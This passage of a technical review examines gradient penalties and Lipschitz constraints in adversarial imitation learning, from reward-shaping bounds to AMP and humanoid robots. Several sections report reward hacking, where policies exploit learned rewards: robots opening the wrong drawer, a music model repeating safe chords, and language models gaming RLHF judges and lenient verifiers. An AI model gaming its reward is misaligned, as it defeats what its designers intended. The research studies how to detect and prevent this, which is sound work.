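Halving every reward halves δ, Q and the bound on Q's slope, but it does not change which policy is best. The absolute slope therefore cannot be the only thing that matters.

A more useful measure is Rachelson and Lagoudakis's influence radius, which compares the slope with the differences in value between actions. If the best action in a state is better than the next best by Δ, it remains the best in every state within a distance of Δ/(2L_Q). With Δ = 1 and L_Q = 5, this distance is 0.1. Halving the rewards halves both Δ and L_Q, so the distance is still 0.1.

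Similarly, a discriminator constraint is useful when it changes the shape of the reward. If the logit is the reward and the constraint only scales the logit down by a constant factor, the best policy stays the same. With the reward -log(1-D), however, scaling the logit changes the reward's shape.

The scale of the reward can still affect training, for example when the algorithm clips gradients. The theorem does not cover these effects, which depend on the optimiser and its settings.

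### Scaling the reward with PURPLE

Blondé and colleagues also propose an extension called PURPLE ("Pessimistic" Reward Preconditioning Enforcing Lipschitzness), which multiplies the learned reward by a factor κ between 0 and 1. If κ does not depend on the states or actions, their bound on the slope of Q falls to κδ/√(1-γ²C), so they describe the value function as "provably more robust". The corrected bound is also multiplied by κ.

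With a constant κ, however, this is the same as halving every reward, so the best policy does not change. Blondé and colleagues compare the effect to lowering the policy's learning rate, assuming an ordinary optimiser. But they train with Adam, which would largely cancel a constant factor.

A second version changes κ over time to cancel the compounding completely. It divides the reward k steps ahead by the product of the previous k amplification factors, each equal to √C. If C is constant, this has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ/√C. With A = 6 and B at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 would become 0.165, and a reward three steps ahead would count for less than half a percent of its value. The value function would be smoother mainly because rewards beyond the next step or two would contribute almost nothing to it.

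The version of PURPLE that Blondé and colleagues tested on Hopper makes κ smaller where a learned model of the dynamics is steep, so it can change which policy is best. In 96-hour runs, the policy learned about as fast and reached about the same return as without PURPLE, but it visited less sensitive parts of the state space and its returns varied less between runs.

Avoiding sensitive states could be useful on a physical robot, but the theorem does not cover this version, as Blondé and colleagues acknowledge. Because κ now depends on the state and action, the slope of κr includes r times the slope of κ, so the new reward can be steeper than the original. The method relies on a positive reward. If the reward is the logit and equals -5, multiplying it by 0.2 raises it to -1, which would encourage the policy to enter sensitive states. The method also needs a dynamics model, a separate threshold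 for each environment and much more computation.

### Smoothing only the value function

In all their off-policy runs, including those that failed without a gradient penalty, Blondé and colleagues used TD3's target policy smoothing, which adds noise to the action in the bootstrapped term. They conclude that a smooth estimate of Q is not enough and that the reward itself must be smooth.

They argue that target policy smoothing amounts to a gradient penalty on Q. Adding a little noise with variance σ² to a network's input during training is roughly equivalent to adding σ²‖∇Q‖² to its loss, with the gradient here taken only with respect to the action. But this equivalence applies to noise in the input of the network being trained, whereas target policy smoothing adds noise to the input of the slowly updated copy that computes the target. Training does not differentiate through the target, so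 although the noise increases the average loss, the added term does not depend on the weights being trained and cannot push them towards a smaller slope.

The technique instead smooths by averaging. Suppose the copy has a bell-shaped peak of height 5 and width 0.05 along one action dimension, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Even if the policy's action is exactly on the peak, the peak adds only about 1.2 to the average target. This can work well against narrow peaks, but only in the action dimensions.

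Maran and colleagues prove that averaging a bounded function over suitably smooth noise gives a function with a limited slope, even if the original was jagged. Harder and Peitz show that adding Gaussian noise to the state at every step makes the value function differentiable, provided that the reward is bounded and differentiable. In their example of a value function without any derivatives, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is enough. Like a smooth reward, noise can therefore make the value function smoother, but noise in the environment or in the executed actions also changes what the policy can achieve.

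The failed runs tested only a limited kind of smoothing in one configuration, so they don't show that a smooth Q would fail in general. A better test would leave the discriminator unpenalised and penalise the slope of the learned Q with respect to both the state and the action.

A smooth Q could not fit a jagged reward exactly. The true value function satisfies r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - γQ(s',μ(s')), so the reward's slope can be at most 1 + γG times the slope of Q. If the reward has a steep peak and G is moderate, a smooth estimate cannot fit all of that peak. This would help the policy if the peak came from overfitting, and hurt it if the peak marked a precise movement the task requires.

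## How far a smooth reward prevents exploitation by the policy

A policy exploits a discriminator when it earns a high learned reward without resembling the expert in the respects that matter. Limiting the slope of the reward prevents narrow spikes of high reward right next to a demonstration, which a policy could otherwise exploit. The reward can still be wrong far from the demonstrations, or depend smoothly on the wrong features.

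### A bound for a single step

Let x_E be a demonstrated state-action pair, and let x be a pair that the policy visits at a distance d from it. The argument for a smooth reward has three premises:

1. The learned reward r is L-Lipschitz. The policy can then earn at most L·d more at x than the reward at x_E.
2. The true reward r*, which measures what the designer actually wants, is L*-Lipschitz. It therefore differs by at most L*·d between x and x_E.
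3. The learned reward is within ε of the true reward at x_E.

Together these give

|r(x) - r*(x)| ≤ ε + (L + L*)·d

With ε = 0.1 and L* = 1, the largest possible error is:

| Distance d | L = 1 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 42.1 |
| 28 | 56.1 | 588.1 |

At a distance of 0.2, the smoother reward can be wrong by at most 0.5 and the steeper one by up to 4.3. L is the Lipschitz constant of the learned reward itself, so a penalty on the slope of the discriminator D does not guarantee a bound on L.

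The premise about ε is the hardest to satisfy in adversarial imitation, because a discriminator measures how expert-like a pair is, not how well the robot is doing. Once the policy matches the expert, the correct logit is zero at every pair, even if the true reward is much higher at some pairs than others. The premise suits a success classifier better, because its designer can check the premise against labelled successes. For a discriminator, it is safer to rely on the first premise alone, which implies that near a demonstration the policy cannot earn much more learned reward than the demonstration does.

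### From single steps to whole policies

To compare whole policies, we give each pair that a policy visits t steps into an episode the weight (1-γ)γ^t. These weights add up to 1, so they define a probability distribution over state-action pairs. The policy's expected return is its average reward under this distribution, divided by 1-γ. If W is the Wasserstein distance between the policy's distribution and the expert's, the duality behind the Wasserstein GAN gives

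learned return of the policy - learned return of the expert ≤ L·W/(1-γ)

With γ = 0.99 and W = 0.2, the policy's advantage is at most 20 for L = 1 and 400 for L = 20. An advantage of 100 requires a distance W from the expert of at least 1 for L = 1, but only 0.05 for L = 20. A smooth reward therefore still allows large exploits, but the policy has to move further from the expert to find them.

Unlike the bound on the slope of Q, this bound stays finite even if the environment strongly amplifies small changes, because W already measures where the policy ends up. But W is an average, so a policy that matches the expert 99% of the time and is 20 units away for the remaining 1% has a W of only about 0.2, even though it could earn up to 20 extra per step during that 1%.

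The same inequality applies to the true reward. If r* is L*-Lipschitz, the policy's true return is at most L*·W/(1-γ) below the expert's, whatever the learned reward is. The purpose of the discriminator is therefore to reduce W, and smoothness is useful only to the extent that it helps reduce W.

### The trade-off in the size of the discriminator class

Xu and colleagues proved a related bound for a policy that learns from a finite sample. With high probability,

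true return of the expert - true return of the policy ≤ C/(1-γ) × (A + S + e)

Here A is the smallest difference from the demonstrations that any available policy can achieve, as measured by the best discriminator in the permitted class. S is the sampling error, and e is the error left by imperfect training. C measures how well the class can express the true reward. It is the smallest total weight needed to write the true reward as a weighted sum of discriminators plus a constant.

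A smaller class has a lower S because fewer functions can fit chance patterns in the sample, but it may have a higher C. Xu and colleagues give the extreme example of a class that contains only constant functions, where every policy appears to match the expert perfectly, however badly it performs.

Lowering the Lipschitz constant does not always improve the bound. Halving every function in the class halves A, S and e but doubles C, so the bound stays the same. A slope limit affects the bound only in relation to another quantity, such as the range of the discriminator's output. Suppose D has a range of 1, while the true reward has a range of 10 and a slope of at most 5. The best limit on D's slope is then about 0.5, which gives D the same ratio of slope to range as the true reward. A higher limit increases S without reducing C, and a lower limit raises C at least as fast as it reduces the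 other terms. The theorem therefore explains why an optimal limit exists, but the limit can't be calculated in a real imitation problem because the slope and range of the true reward are unknown.

Xu and colleagues also ran GAIL on three simulated locomotion tasks with gradient penalties of strength 0, 0.1, 1 and 10, using three random seeds. Penalties of 0.1 and 1 worked better than no penalty or a penalty of 10. This fits the trade-off, but a low true return can have several causes. The unpenalised policies may have exploited the discriminator or received too little information from it.

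### Far from the demonstrations

The error bound grows in proportion to d, which is often large even for good behaviour. If the 393 inputs of the humanoid discriminator were independent with a standard deviation of 1, a new pair from the expert would be about 25 away from the nearest of 500 demonstrated pairs. Real movements are much more regular, so the true distance is smaller, but a policy can still imitate well without being close to any particular demonstration.

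Discriminators treat new expert behaviour differently from the recordings they trained on. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay on the table. A GAIL discriminator's output approached 1 on its training demonstrations but was below 0.5 on 25 held-out demonstrations, which means it classified correct human behaviour as the policy's.

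A gradient penalty also leaves room for exploitation because it limits the reward's slope only at sampled points. Training moves the policy towards high reward, so the policy may well find a steep region elsewhere. Spectral normalisation prevents such steep regions, but the reward can still rise gradually to a wrong value over a broad area.

### A smooth reward for the wrong feature

Under the Lipschitz premises, pairs with similar inputs count as similar behaviour, which is often false for camera images. A different background changes thousands of pixels without affecting the task, while a gripper that closes slightly too early may change only a few pixels.

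*SeMAIL* (2023) describes an experiment with a simulated running robot in which the expert's and the policy's videos had different backgrounds. An earlier method, V-MAIL, kept the background in its internal representation. Its discriminator gave the policy's behaviour a near-zero probability of coming from the expert, so the policy received almost no useful reward. SeMAIL kept only the robot's body, and the probability was close to 0.5.

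A slope limit does not prevent the discriminator from relying on features that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose the expert's data differ from the policy's by 0.2 in a feature that matters for the task and by 2 in background brightness. The 1-Lipschitz linear logit that best separates them has a slope of 0.995 with respect to brightness and only 0.1 with respect to the task feature. About 99% of the difference in logit then comes from the background, even though the function is smooth.

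Żołna and colleagues found that, with two extra blocks on the table, GAIL's discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks had started in all 100 demonstrations. The policy did much better when the researchers started its training episodes from those same positions, so that the positions no longer distinguished its data from the demonstrations. Spectral normalisation performed slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed with the extra blocks. They argue that strong general-purpose regularisation can make the problem worse, because irrelevant features are often easier to use than relevant ones.

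Their own method, TRAIL, instead trains the discriminator to ignore differences unrelated to the task. It penalises the discriminator for distinguishing expert from policy episodes by their first ten frames, when hardly any of the task has happened yet. On the task with extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180 out of a possible 200, while a version of GAIL with the same early stopping of episodes but without this penalty scored about 30. Both methods also used data augmentation, such as random changes in brightness and cropping. Without augmentation, their scores fell to about 10 and 5 respectively, so the penalty was not sufficient by itself.

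In most of these failures, the policy gets a low reward whatever it does because it cannot change the background or the colour of its gripper. This is not exploitation in the strict sense. Exploitation becomes possible when the policy can influence the irrelevant feature. For example, it might push the extra blocks to where they lay in a demonstration instead of lifting the red one.

### Near misses

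The Lipschitz inequality also gives a lower bound on the reward at x, r(x_E) - L·d. A failure that looks very similar to a demonstration must therefore earn almost as much reward as the demonstration.

Suppose a robot has to insert a peg whose position has a standard deviation of 50 millimetres in the demonstrations. A miss of 5 millimetres is then only 0.1 standard deviations from success. If the true reward is 1 for success and 0 for a miss, its slope must reach at least 10 between the two positions. A learned reward with L = 1 can differ by at most 0.1 between them, so it must be wrong by at least 0.45 at one of them.

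A threshold can remove this small difference entirely. *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots assembly tasks such as peg insertion, trains one success classifier per task on camera images. The robot gets a reward of 1 if the classifier's probability is above 0.85, and 0 otherwise, so the reward is a step function even if the classifier is smooth. A probability of 0.85 corresponds to a logit of about 1.73. If the logit were 1-Lipschitz and equal to 3 at a real success, every image within a distance of about 1.27 from that success would also earn the reward. A slope limit on a thresholded classifier therefore sets a minimum size for the rewarded region, which is harmful if the region contains failures.

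Rewarding failures tends to harm learning more than leaving successes unrewarded. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reports that random false positives did far more harm than random false negatives when a policy was trained with DDPG. Systematic false positives are likely to be worse still, because the policy can learn to trigger them.

These examples suggest a lower limit for L as well as an upper one. If a behaviour at distance d must get a reward at least m lower than the demonstration's, L must be at least m/d. For precise tasks, it may be more practical to rescale the important inputs than to raise L for all of them.

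### Discriminators that keep training

The bounds so far treat the reward as fixed, but in GAIL the discriminator keeps training. If the policy finds an exploit, the state-action pairs involved enter the discriminator's data as negative examples. The more often the policy visits them, the more the discriminator lowers their reward. This correction needs no slope limit, and it also applies to pairs that no demonstration or penalty point covered before.

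Success classifiers can use the same mechanism. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, includes a method called VICE that adds every state the policy visits to the classifier's negative examples and updates the classifier after each iteration. This turns the classifier into a discriminator, but also brings back the problem of labelling successful behaviour as negative. Żołna and colleagues reduced that problem by ending an episode once the discriminator's score had stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row, so that successes rarely entered the policy's data.

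A strict slope limit keeps exploits near the demonstrations from earning much more than the expert, but it can also slow their correction by preventing the discriminator from sharply lowering their reward. Suppose a demonstration has a logit of 2 and an exploit is 0.5 away from it. A 1-Lipschitz discriminator cannot lower the exploit's logit below 1.5 without lowering the demonstration's too. Under the reward -log(1-D), the exploit would still earn 1.70, which is 80% of the demonstration's 2.13. With a Lipschitz constant of 20, the discriminator could reduce the exploit's reward to almost zero.

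Some evidence suggests that a discriminator that continues training can reduce exploitation of another reward. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody. A fixed, learned reward measured how well the chords fitted the melody, and the model exploited it by repeating a few safe chords. The researchers then added a discriminator that compared the model's chord sequences with real ones, and used -log(1-D) as an additional reward.

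To keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy, they updated it only when this additional reward had recently averaged more than 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. They also softened its labels. An otherwise identical version without the adversarial reward fitted the melody well, but its chords were less varied. With the discriminator, the chords became more varied and still fitted the melody. In a study with 12 experienced musicians, the new system scored significantly higher than an earlier one for adapting quickly and for giving the player a sense of control.

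The experiment compared versions with and without a discriminator. A third version with a frozen discriminator would have shown how much of the benefit came from continuing to train it.

### Frozen rewards

A frozen reward cannot correct an exploit, so any protection has to come from its original training. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that a policy can learn to reach states that are unlike the classifier's training data and that the classifier mislabels as successes. According to the paper, the extent of this problem depends strongly on the negative examples, and avoiding it altogether would require negative examples from the whole state space. Its proposed method instead has a person label a modest number of states during training. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes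 a simpler precaution used for some tasks, in which the researchers recorded extra examples of the classifier's false positives and false negatives and added them to its training data.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured exploitation of frozen rewards in *CriticHack*. They fine-tuned a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction. The simulator recorded which drawer opened, but Robometer had no access to that record.

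| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The policy started with a success rate of 17.2% and a wrong-drawer failure rate of 14.1%. The effect also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 8.3% before fine-tuning, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure.

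On the usual test, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because most other failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result by arguing that an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is higher than that of the behaviour it can replace. The robot may therefore open the wrong drawer more often even if this scores no better than success, as long as it scores better than the robot's typical failure.

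The Lipschitz bound limits how much more than the expert a policy can earn, but an exploit that earns less than the expert can still be reinforced if it earns more than the policy's current behaviour. A smoother reward might not help at all, because a robot opening the wrong drawer looks much like one opening the right drawer. Luo and colleagues did not test this, since they compared reward models rather than Lipschitz bounds.

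To address the irrelevant feature, they re-rendered each recording with every object the instruction did not mention returned to its starting position, and scored the re-rendered version. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points.

### Gradient regularisation in language models

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained language models with imperfect rewards and penalised the size of the expected reward's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. This steers the policy towards flat regions of a reward that stays the same. A discriminator penalty limits a different gradient and changes the reward, so their result does not show that a smooth reward prevents exploitation.

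The theory shares a premise with the Lipschitz argument. If the true reward is L*-Lipschitz, the true rewards of two actions a distance δ apart differ by at most L*·δ. If their learned rewards differ by more than that, at least one learned reward is wrong. Steep regions of the learned reward are therefore suspect, and a policy can avoid these errors by staying out of those regions.

In the experiments, the penalty worked better than the usual method of keeping the policy close to its starting point. In one run on school mathematics problems, with a small language model as the judge, the gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the judge, and the penalty prevented this. But the theory assumes continuous actions, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that distance is hard to define for text and that they do not show whether the penalty prevents convergence to flat but incorrect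 regions.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give a simple example of such a region in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. If an automatic checker accepts every answer, the expected reward is always 1 and its gradient is zero. A gradient penalty then has no effect, although wrong answers earn full reward. The equivalent in imitation is a constant discriminator, which has a Lipschitz constant of zero and gives no information about behaviour.

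A more general limit has also been proved for fixed checkers that accept all correct answers. Swapping the correct and incorrect answers among those the checker accepts would leave the training record unchanged, so no correction based on that record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. Such a guarantee requires extra information about correctness, such as a person checking some of the accepted answers.

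A slope limit on a frozen discriminator has much the same limitation, because it adds no information about which behaviour is right. Demonstrations do add information, but they do not show which of the expert's features matter.

### Retraining on a frozen discriminator

A more direct test for imitation is to learn a reward with and without a gradient penalty, freeze it, and train a new policy on it from scratch. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, did this for GAIL, AIRL (a relative of GAIL whose discriminator has a structure meant to give a reusable reward) and MEIRL (a maximum-entropy method). They used ten demonstrations per task and added noise to some of the expert's actions to make the demonstrations more diverse.

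The new policies trained for a million steps with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, on robots whose body masses the researchers had randomly changed. The table gives the average true return without and with the penalty:

| Task | Expert | AIRL | GAIL | MEIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 / 1,194 | -746 / 221 | -67 / -365 |
| Walker2d | 3,565 | -3 / 3,388 | 328 / 553 | 169 / 917 |
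| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 / 3,383 | 1,638 / 1,832 | 3 / 1,045 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 / 4,389 | 886 / 1,404 | -177 / -335 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 / 1,789 | 123 / 77 | 56 / 1,001 |

The penalty gave a higher average in 11 of the 15 cases. The clearest improvement was for AIRL on Hopper, where the average was about 3,300 higher, many times the variation between runs. In many other cases the variation was as large as the difference. For example, AIRL on Ant with the penalty had a standard deviation of 1,583, larger than its average. The comparison also slightly favoured the penalty, because Ovinnikov and colleagues chose its strength separately for each task.

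It is unclear how much of the improvement came from preventing exploitation. Returns near zero on Hopper and Walker2d suggest the robots fell almost immediately. A mostly negative frozen reward would encourage this through survival bias. A nearly flat reward could also leave the robot unable to learn to stand.

Ovinnikov and colleagues also tested their own penalty, which discourages the reward from using features that predict expert behaviour for only some of the experts. It had a higher average than the gradient penalty in 14 of the 15 cases, although they tried more combinations of settings for it. In a small grid world, a penalty on the spectral norm made the reward simpler than the unregularised one, but removed the gradual increase towards the goal that all the experts had in common. Their own penalty preserved this increase. These results fit the view that irrelevant features cause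 much of the problem and that smoothness does not remove them.

Recording the learned return alongside the true return would separate exploitation from the other explanations. If a new policy matches or exceeds the expert's learned return but has a much lower true return, it has exploited the reward. If both returns are low, it has failed to learn. Luo and colleagues tracked both the learned score and the actual outcome, but did not test the effect of a Lipschitz constraint. Ovinnikov and colleagues varied the constraint, but compared only true returns. So none of these experiments directly measures how much a Lipschitz constraint reduces exploitation in adversarial imitation. Adding the learned returns of the expert and of each retrained policy to the comparison by Ovinnikov and colleagues would provide that measurement without further training, as long as the frozen rewards and policies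 still exist.

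## Gradient penalties in character animation and legged robots

Animators and roboticists often want a simulated character or a robot to perform a task and move naturally. A simple formula can reward a task such as walking at a given speed, but natural movement is hard to capture in a formula. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) used a discriminator to reward natural movement and found that the gradient penalty was the most important component of their design. Several humanoid methods from 2026 keep the penalty, although the papers introducing them do not test it.

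### Adversarial motion priors

In AMP, the policy's reward is a weighted sum of a task reward and a style reward, and Peng and colleagues gave each a weight of 0.5. The style reward comes from a discriminator that compares the character's movements with recorded ones, mostly motion capture of people.

Motion capture records poses but not the motor commands that would produce them, so the discriminator takes two consecutive states instead of a state and an action. For each state it receives the velocity of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. It receives no information about the task, so the same clips can be used for different tasks.

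The discriminator has no sigmoid. Its output is an unbounded score f, which Peng and colleagues write as D although it is not a probability. Training pushes f towards 1 on the clips and towards -1 on the character's own movements:

loss = E_clips[(f - 1)²] + E_policy[(f + 1)²] + (w/2) · E_clips[‖∇f‖²]

The last term is the R1 penalty, with w = 10. The style reward is

r = max(0, 1 - 0.25(f - 1)²)

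It equals 1 at f = 1, 0.75 at f = 0, and 0 at f = -1 or below.

This reward depends on the same density ratio as GAIL's. Without the penalty, the best score for a transition is f = (p - q)/(p + q), where p is its density in the clips and q its density in the policy's data. This equals 2D - 1, where D = p/(p + q) is the output of a perfect cross-entropy discriminator, so the reward is 1 - (1 - D)². When the policy matches the clips, D = 1/2 and the reward is 0.75 for every transition.

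The slope of the reward is |1 - f|/2 times the slope of the score f when f is between -1 and 3, and zero outside that range. The reward is therefore never steeper than the score, so any limit on the score's slope also applies to the reward's slope.

AMP failed to learn the front flip, and the character learned to shuffle forwards without falling instead. Survival bias may have contributed to this failure, because the reward is never negative.

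Peng and colleagues chose the squared loss because the sigmoid in a cross-entropy discriminator can saturate. With the squared loss, scores stop growing once they reach 1 and -1. But f can still jump between these values over a tiny distance, and the reward is exactly zero wherever f is at or below -1. Without a gradient penalty, the reward can therefore still be flat with narrow peaks.

### Why a weight of 10 does not flatten the reward

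In the earlier one-dimensional example, a penalty with a target slope of zero and a strength of 10 made the reward almost constant. The expert's data and the policy's data were only 1 apart in that example, and the effect depends strongly on this distance. If f falls in a straight line from the clips to the policy's data at a distance d, AMP's loss is lowest when the two scores differ by

2d²/(d² + w)

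The difference would be 2 without a penalty. With w = 10 it is 0.18 for d = 1, but 1.82 for d = 10 and 1.97 for d = 28. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, where distances of this size are normal, the penalty hardly reduces the discriminator's ability to separate the two datasets.

A real network is even less restricted, because it can be flat at the clips and steep elsewhere.

### What happened without the penalty

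Peng and colleagues tested the penalty on policies that each imitated a single clip, with no task reward. They trained a humanoid to walk, roll, cartwheel and do backflips, among other skills, and also trained a dog and a Tyrannosaurus rex. They compared the full method with one version without the gradient penalty and another whose discriminator received no velocities. For each, they measured the average distance between the character's joints and those in the clip, after aligning the two in time.

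Without the penalty, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final movements had visible flaws. The penalty also made learning substantially faster on many skills. The velocity inputs mattered for some motions. Without them, a character that should have rolled tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground.

The comparison consists of learning curves, with no final scores for the unpenalised version, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. Peng and colleagues did not vary the loss or the replay buffer, so they showed only that the penalty was the more important of two components. They also tested its effect only on single clips, while their largest dataset had 56 clips totalling 434 seconds. The penalty may be less important there, because a discriminator has more difficulty memorising that much data.

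### Why the penalty mattered more than on GAIL's benchmarks

AMP trains its policy with PPO on fresh data. On-policy GAIL could reach peak performance without a penalty in the experiments of Blondé and colleagues, so something other than the policy's training data must explain why AMP needed one. The two set-ups differ in several ways:

| | On-policy GAIL | AMP on single clips |
|---|---|---|
| Reference data | Up to about 500 pairs from a trained policy | 0.45 to 2.9 seconds of recorded or animated motion |
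| Discriminator's hidden layers | 100 and 100 units | 1,024 and 512 units |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Negative examples | Current policy | Replay buffer of 100,000 transitions |
| Measure of success | Task return | Pose error and visual quality |

The amount of data is probably one of the main reasons. The humanoid's running clip lasts 0.8 seconds, or 24 policy steps. The discriminator has 524,288 weights between its two hidden layers alone, or about 22,000 per step. The humanoid discriminator of Blondé and colleagues had about 100 weights per expert pair.

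The source of the data is likely to matter just as much. In the GAIL benchmarks, the expert is a policy that controls the same simulated robot, so a perfect copy is possible. A motion-capture actor has a different body from the character, and Peng and colleagues note that the character may be physically unable to reproduce the recorded transitions exactly. The discriminator can then detect a difference in even the best imitation, and without a gradient penalty it can turn a tiny difference into a large drop in reward.

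The loss is a less likely explanation, because squared error gives the scores finite targets, which should make a penalty less necessary than with cross-entropy. The replay buffer probably also matters little. The policy adds 4,096 transitions per iteration, so the buffer covers about 24 iterations. PPO with the small learning rate used here changes the policy only slightly in that time.

Bootstrapping could contribute a little. AMP's value targets combine estimates that use different numbers of actual rewards before the bootstrapped term, about 20 on average in a long episode. That is twice as many as in the off-policy experiments of Blondé and colleagues, so errors in the value function should matter less.

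The comparison also depends on how success is measured. A simulated robot can run fast and earn a high return with twitching arms, but in animation that would count as a failure. Peng and colleagues describe fluctuations and visual flaws, not a complete failure to learn. A benchmark that records only the task return could miss such flaws.

An experiment could separate the effects of the data's source and amount. It would train a policy on a clip, record the policy's motion for the same length of time, and use that recording as the reference for a new policy, trained with and without the penalty. The new reference would be as short as the original clip but physically reproducible. If the penalty then made little difference, the mismatch between actor and character would be the main reason it helps with the original clip.

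### An ensemble with a different penalty

Xu and Karamouzas (2021), in *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control*, developed a similar method at about the same time but made nearly every choice differently. They use 32 discriminators, which share all layers except the last. Each has a hinge loss:

loss = E_policy[max(0, 1 + f)] + E_clips[max(0, 1 - f)]

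A sample stops contributing to the loss once its score is beyond -1 or 1 on the correct side. Xu and Karamouzas use the WGAN-GP gradient penalty, with a target slope of 1 and a weight of 10. They compute the reward by clipping each discriminator's score to between -1 and 1 and averaging the results.

They tested the penalty on a spinning jump and a long jump, two of their harder skills. Without it, the policy hardly learned anything within their limit of 20 million samples. The discriminators easily distinguished the character's movements from the reference motions, so the reward stayed very low. This is a clearer failure than the one in AMP, and it matches the standard account of a saturated discriminator.

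Survival bias may have made the problem worse. If every discriminator gives the character a score of -1 or below, the reward is -1 per step, so the character gets a higher total reward by falling over early. A saturated AMP discriminator gives a reward of 0, so it creates no such incentive.

Even with the gradient penalty, training was ineffective with one or eight discriminators, while 64 discriminators were too insensitive to small errors. Xu and Karamouzas argue that disagreement among the discriminators makes them harder to train, which prevents overfitting early on.

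The clipping suggests another explanation. Each discriminator receives five frames of 105 numbers, or 525 inputs. If each input has a standard deviation of 1, two unrelated samples are about 32 apart. A score with a slope of 1 along the line between them changes by 32, but the clipped reward can change by at most 2. The hinge loss does not discourage scores beyond the margin, and the two-sided penalty encourages the slope to continue there, so a single discriminator's reward can be flat along most of the line. Discriminators with different last layers may reach the clipping limits at different points, which would make their average reward rise more gradually.

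The two methods also differ in their use of velocities. Xu and Karamouzas found that adding velocities to the discriminators' inputs made learning harder, because the character could not match the recorded velocities precisely even when its poses looked right. This supports the view that unavoidable differences between actor and character are a large part of the problem. Their discriminators could still infer speed from five frames of poses, while AMP's discriminator receives only two frames, which may be why AMP needed velocities for rolling.

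Xu and Karamouzas also use the trained discriminators to decide when the character can switch skills. It switches only if the new skill's discriminators score its recent poses highly enough. In 10,000 attempted switches from a long jump to running, a threshold of 0.1 was enough for a success rate above 95%. The running discriminators' scores were therefore informative about long-jump poses, which they had not learned to recognise. The experiment did not include discriminators without a gradient penalty, so it does not show whether the penalty contributed to this result.

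### Humanoid robots in 2025 and 2026

Peng and colleagues trained each policy for between 30 and 140 hours on 16 processor cores. Researchers now usually simulate thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics card. For example, *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 4,096 simulations and an AMP reward to teach a humanoid to walk and to stand up after a fall.

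*T-GMP* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 49,152 transitions for each policy update, twelve times as many as AMP. At that rate, a replay buffer of AMP's size would hold transitions from only about two updates, so the discriminator's negative examples would be almost on-policy.

Four humanoid methods from 2026 keep the squared loss and a penalty with a target slope of zero:

- In T-GMP, the discriminator also receives information about the terrain, and a generative model supplies reference motions that suit it.
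- RoboStriker, by Yin, Cao and colleagues (2026), trains humanoids to box. It uses AMP while the robot learns to strike a stationary opponent and as a smaller part of the reward in later matches.
- ADP, by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), replaces poses with physical quantities such as momentum and contact forces, and takes its reference data from trajectory optimisation instead of people.
- DAMP, by Shen, Cui and colleagues (2026), trains a humanoid to cross stairs, slopes and rough ground without cameras.

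The papers write the loss with different constant factors, so the same coefficient does not mean the same strength. The last column of this table gives the coefficient that would match AMP's penalty relative to the rest of the loss:

| Method | Where the penalty applies | Coefficient equivalent to AMP's 10 |
|---|---|---|
| T-GMP | Generated reference motions | 10 |
| RoboStriker | Motion capture | 5 |
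| ADP | Optimised trajectories | 2.5 |
| DAMP | Interpolated points | 2.5 |

Using 10 as the coefficient in ADP's formula would therefore make the penalty four times as strong as AMP's. Lee et al. and Shen et al. do not state their coefficients, which makes their discriminators hard to reproduce.

DAMP gives its reward as max(0, 1 - f/4), but training pushes f towards 1/2 on the expert's data and -1/2 on the policy's. The formula would therefore give a perfect imitation a lower reward (0.875) than a movement that the discriminator classifies as the policy's (1.125). It is probably a misprint, since the trained robot worked. A formula that matches AMP's reward at these targets is max(0, 1 - (f - 1/2)²).

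T-GMP's penalty formula treats the discriminator's input as the robot's movement and the features that a small network computes from a terrain map. If the penalty covers those features, the small network can enlarge them while the next layer shrinks its weights, which lowers the penalty without making the score less sensitive to the terrain. Taking the gradient with respect to the map itself would avoid this.

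None of the four papers tests the penalty by removing it. Yin and colleagues removed the whole style reward, which reduced the share of punches that landed from 0.685 to 0.490. Shen and colleagues did the same, and the average difficulty level the robot reached on stairs fell from 5.76 to 4.74. These results show that imitation helps with the task, but a discriminator without a penalty might have helped just as much.

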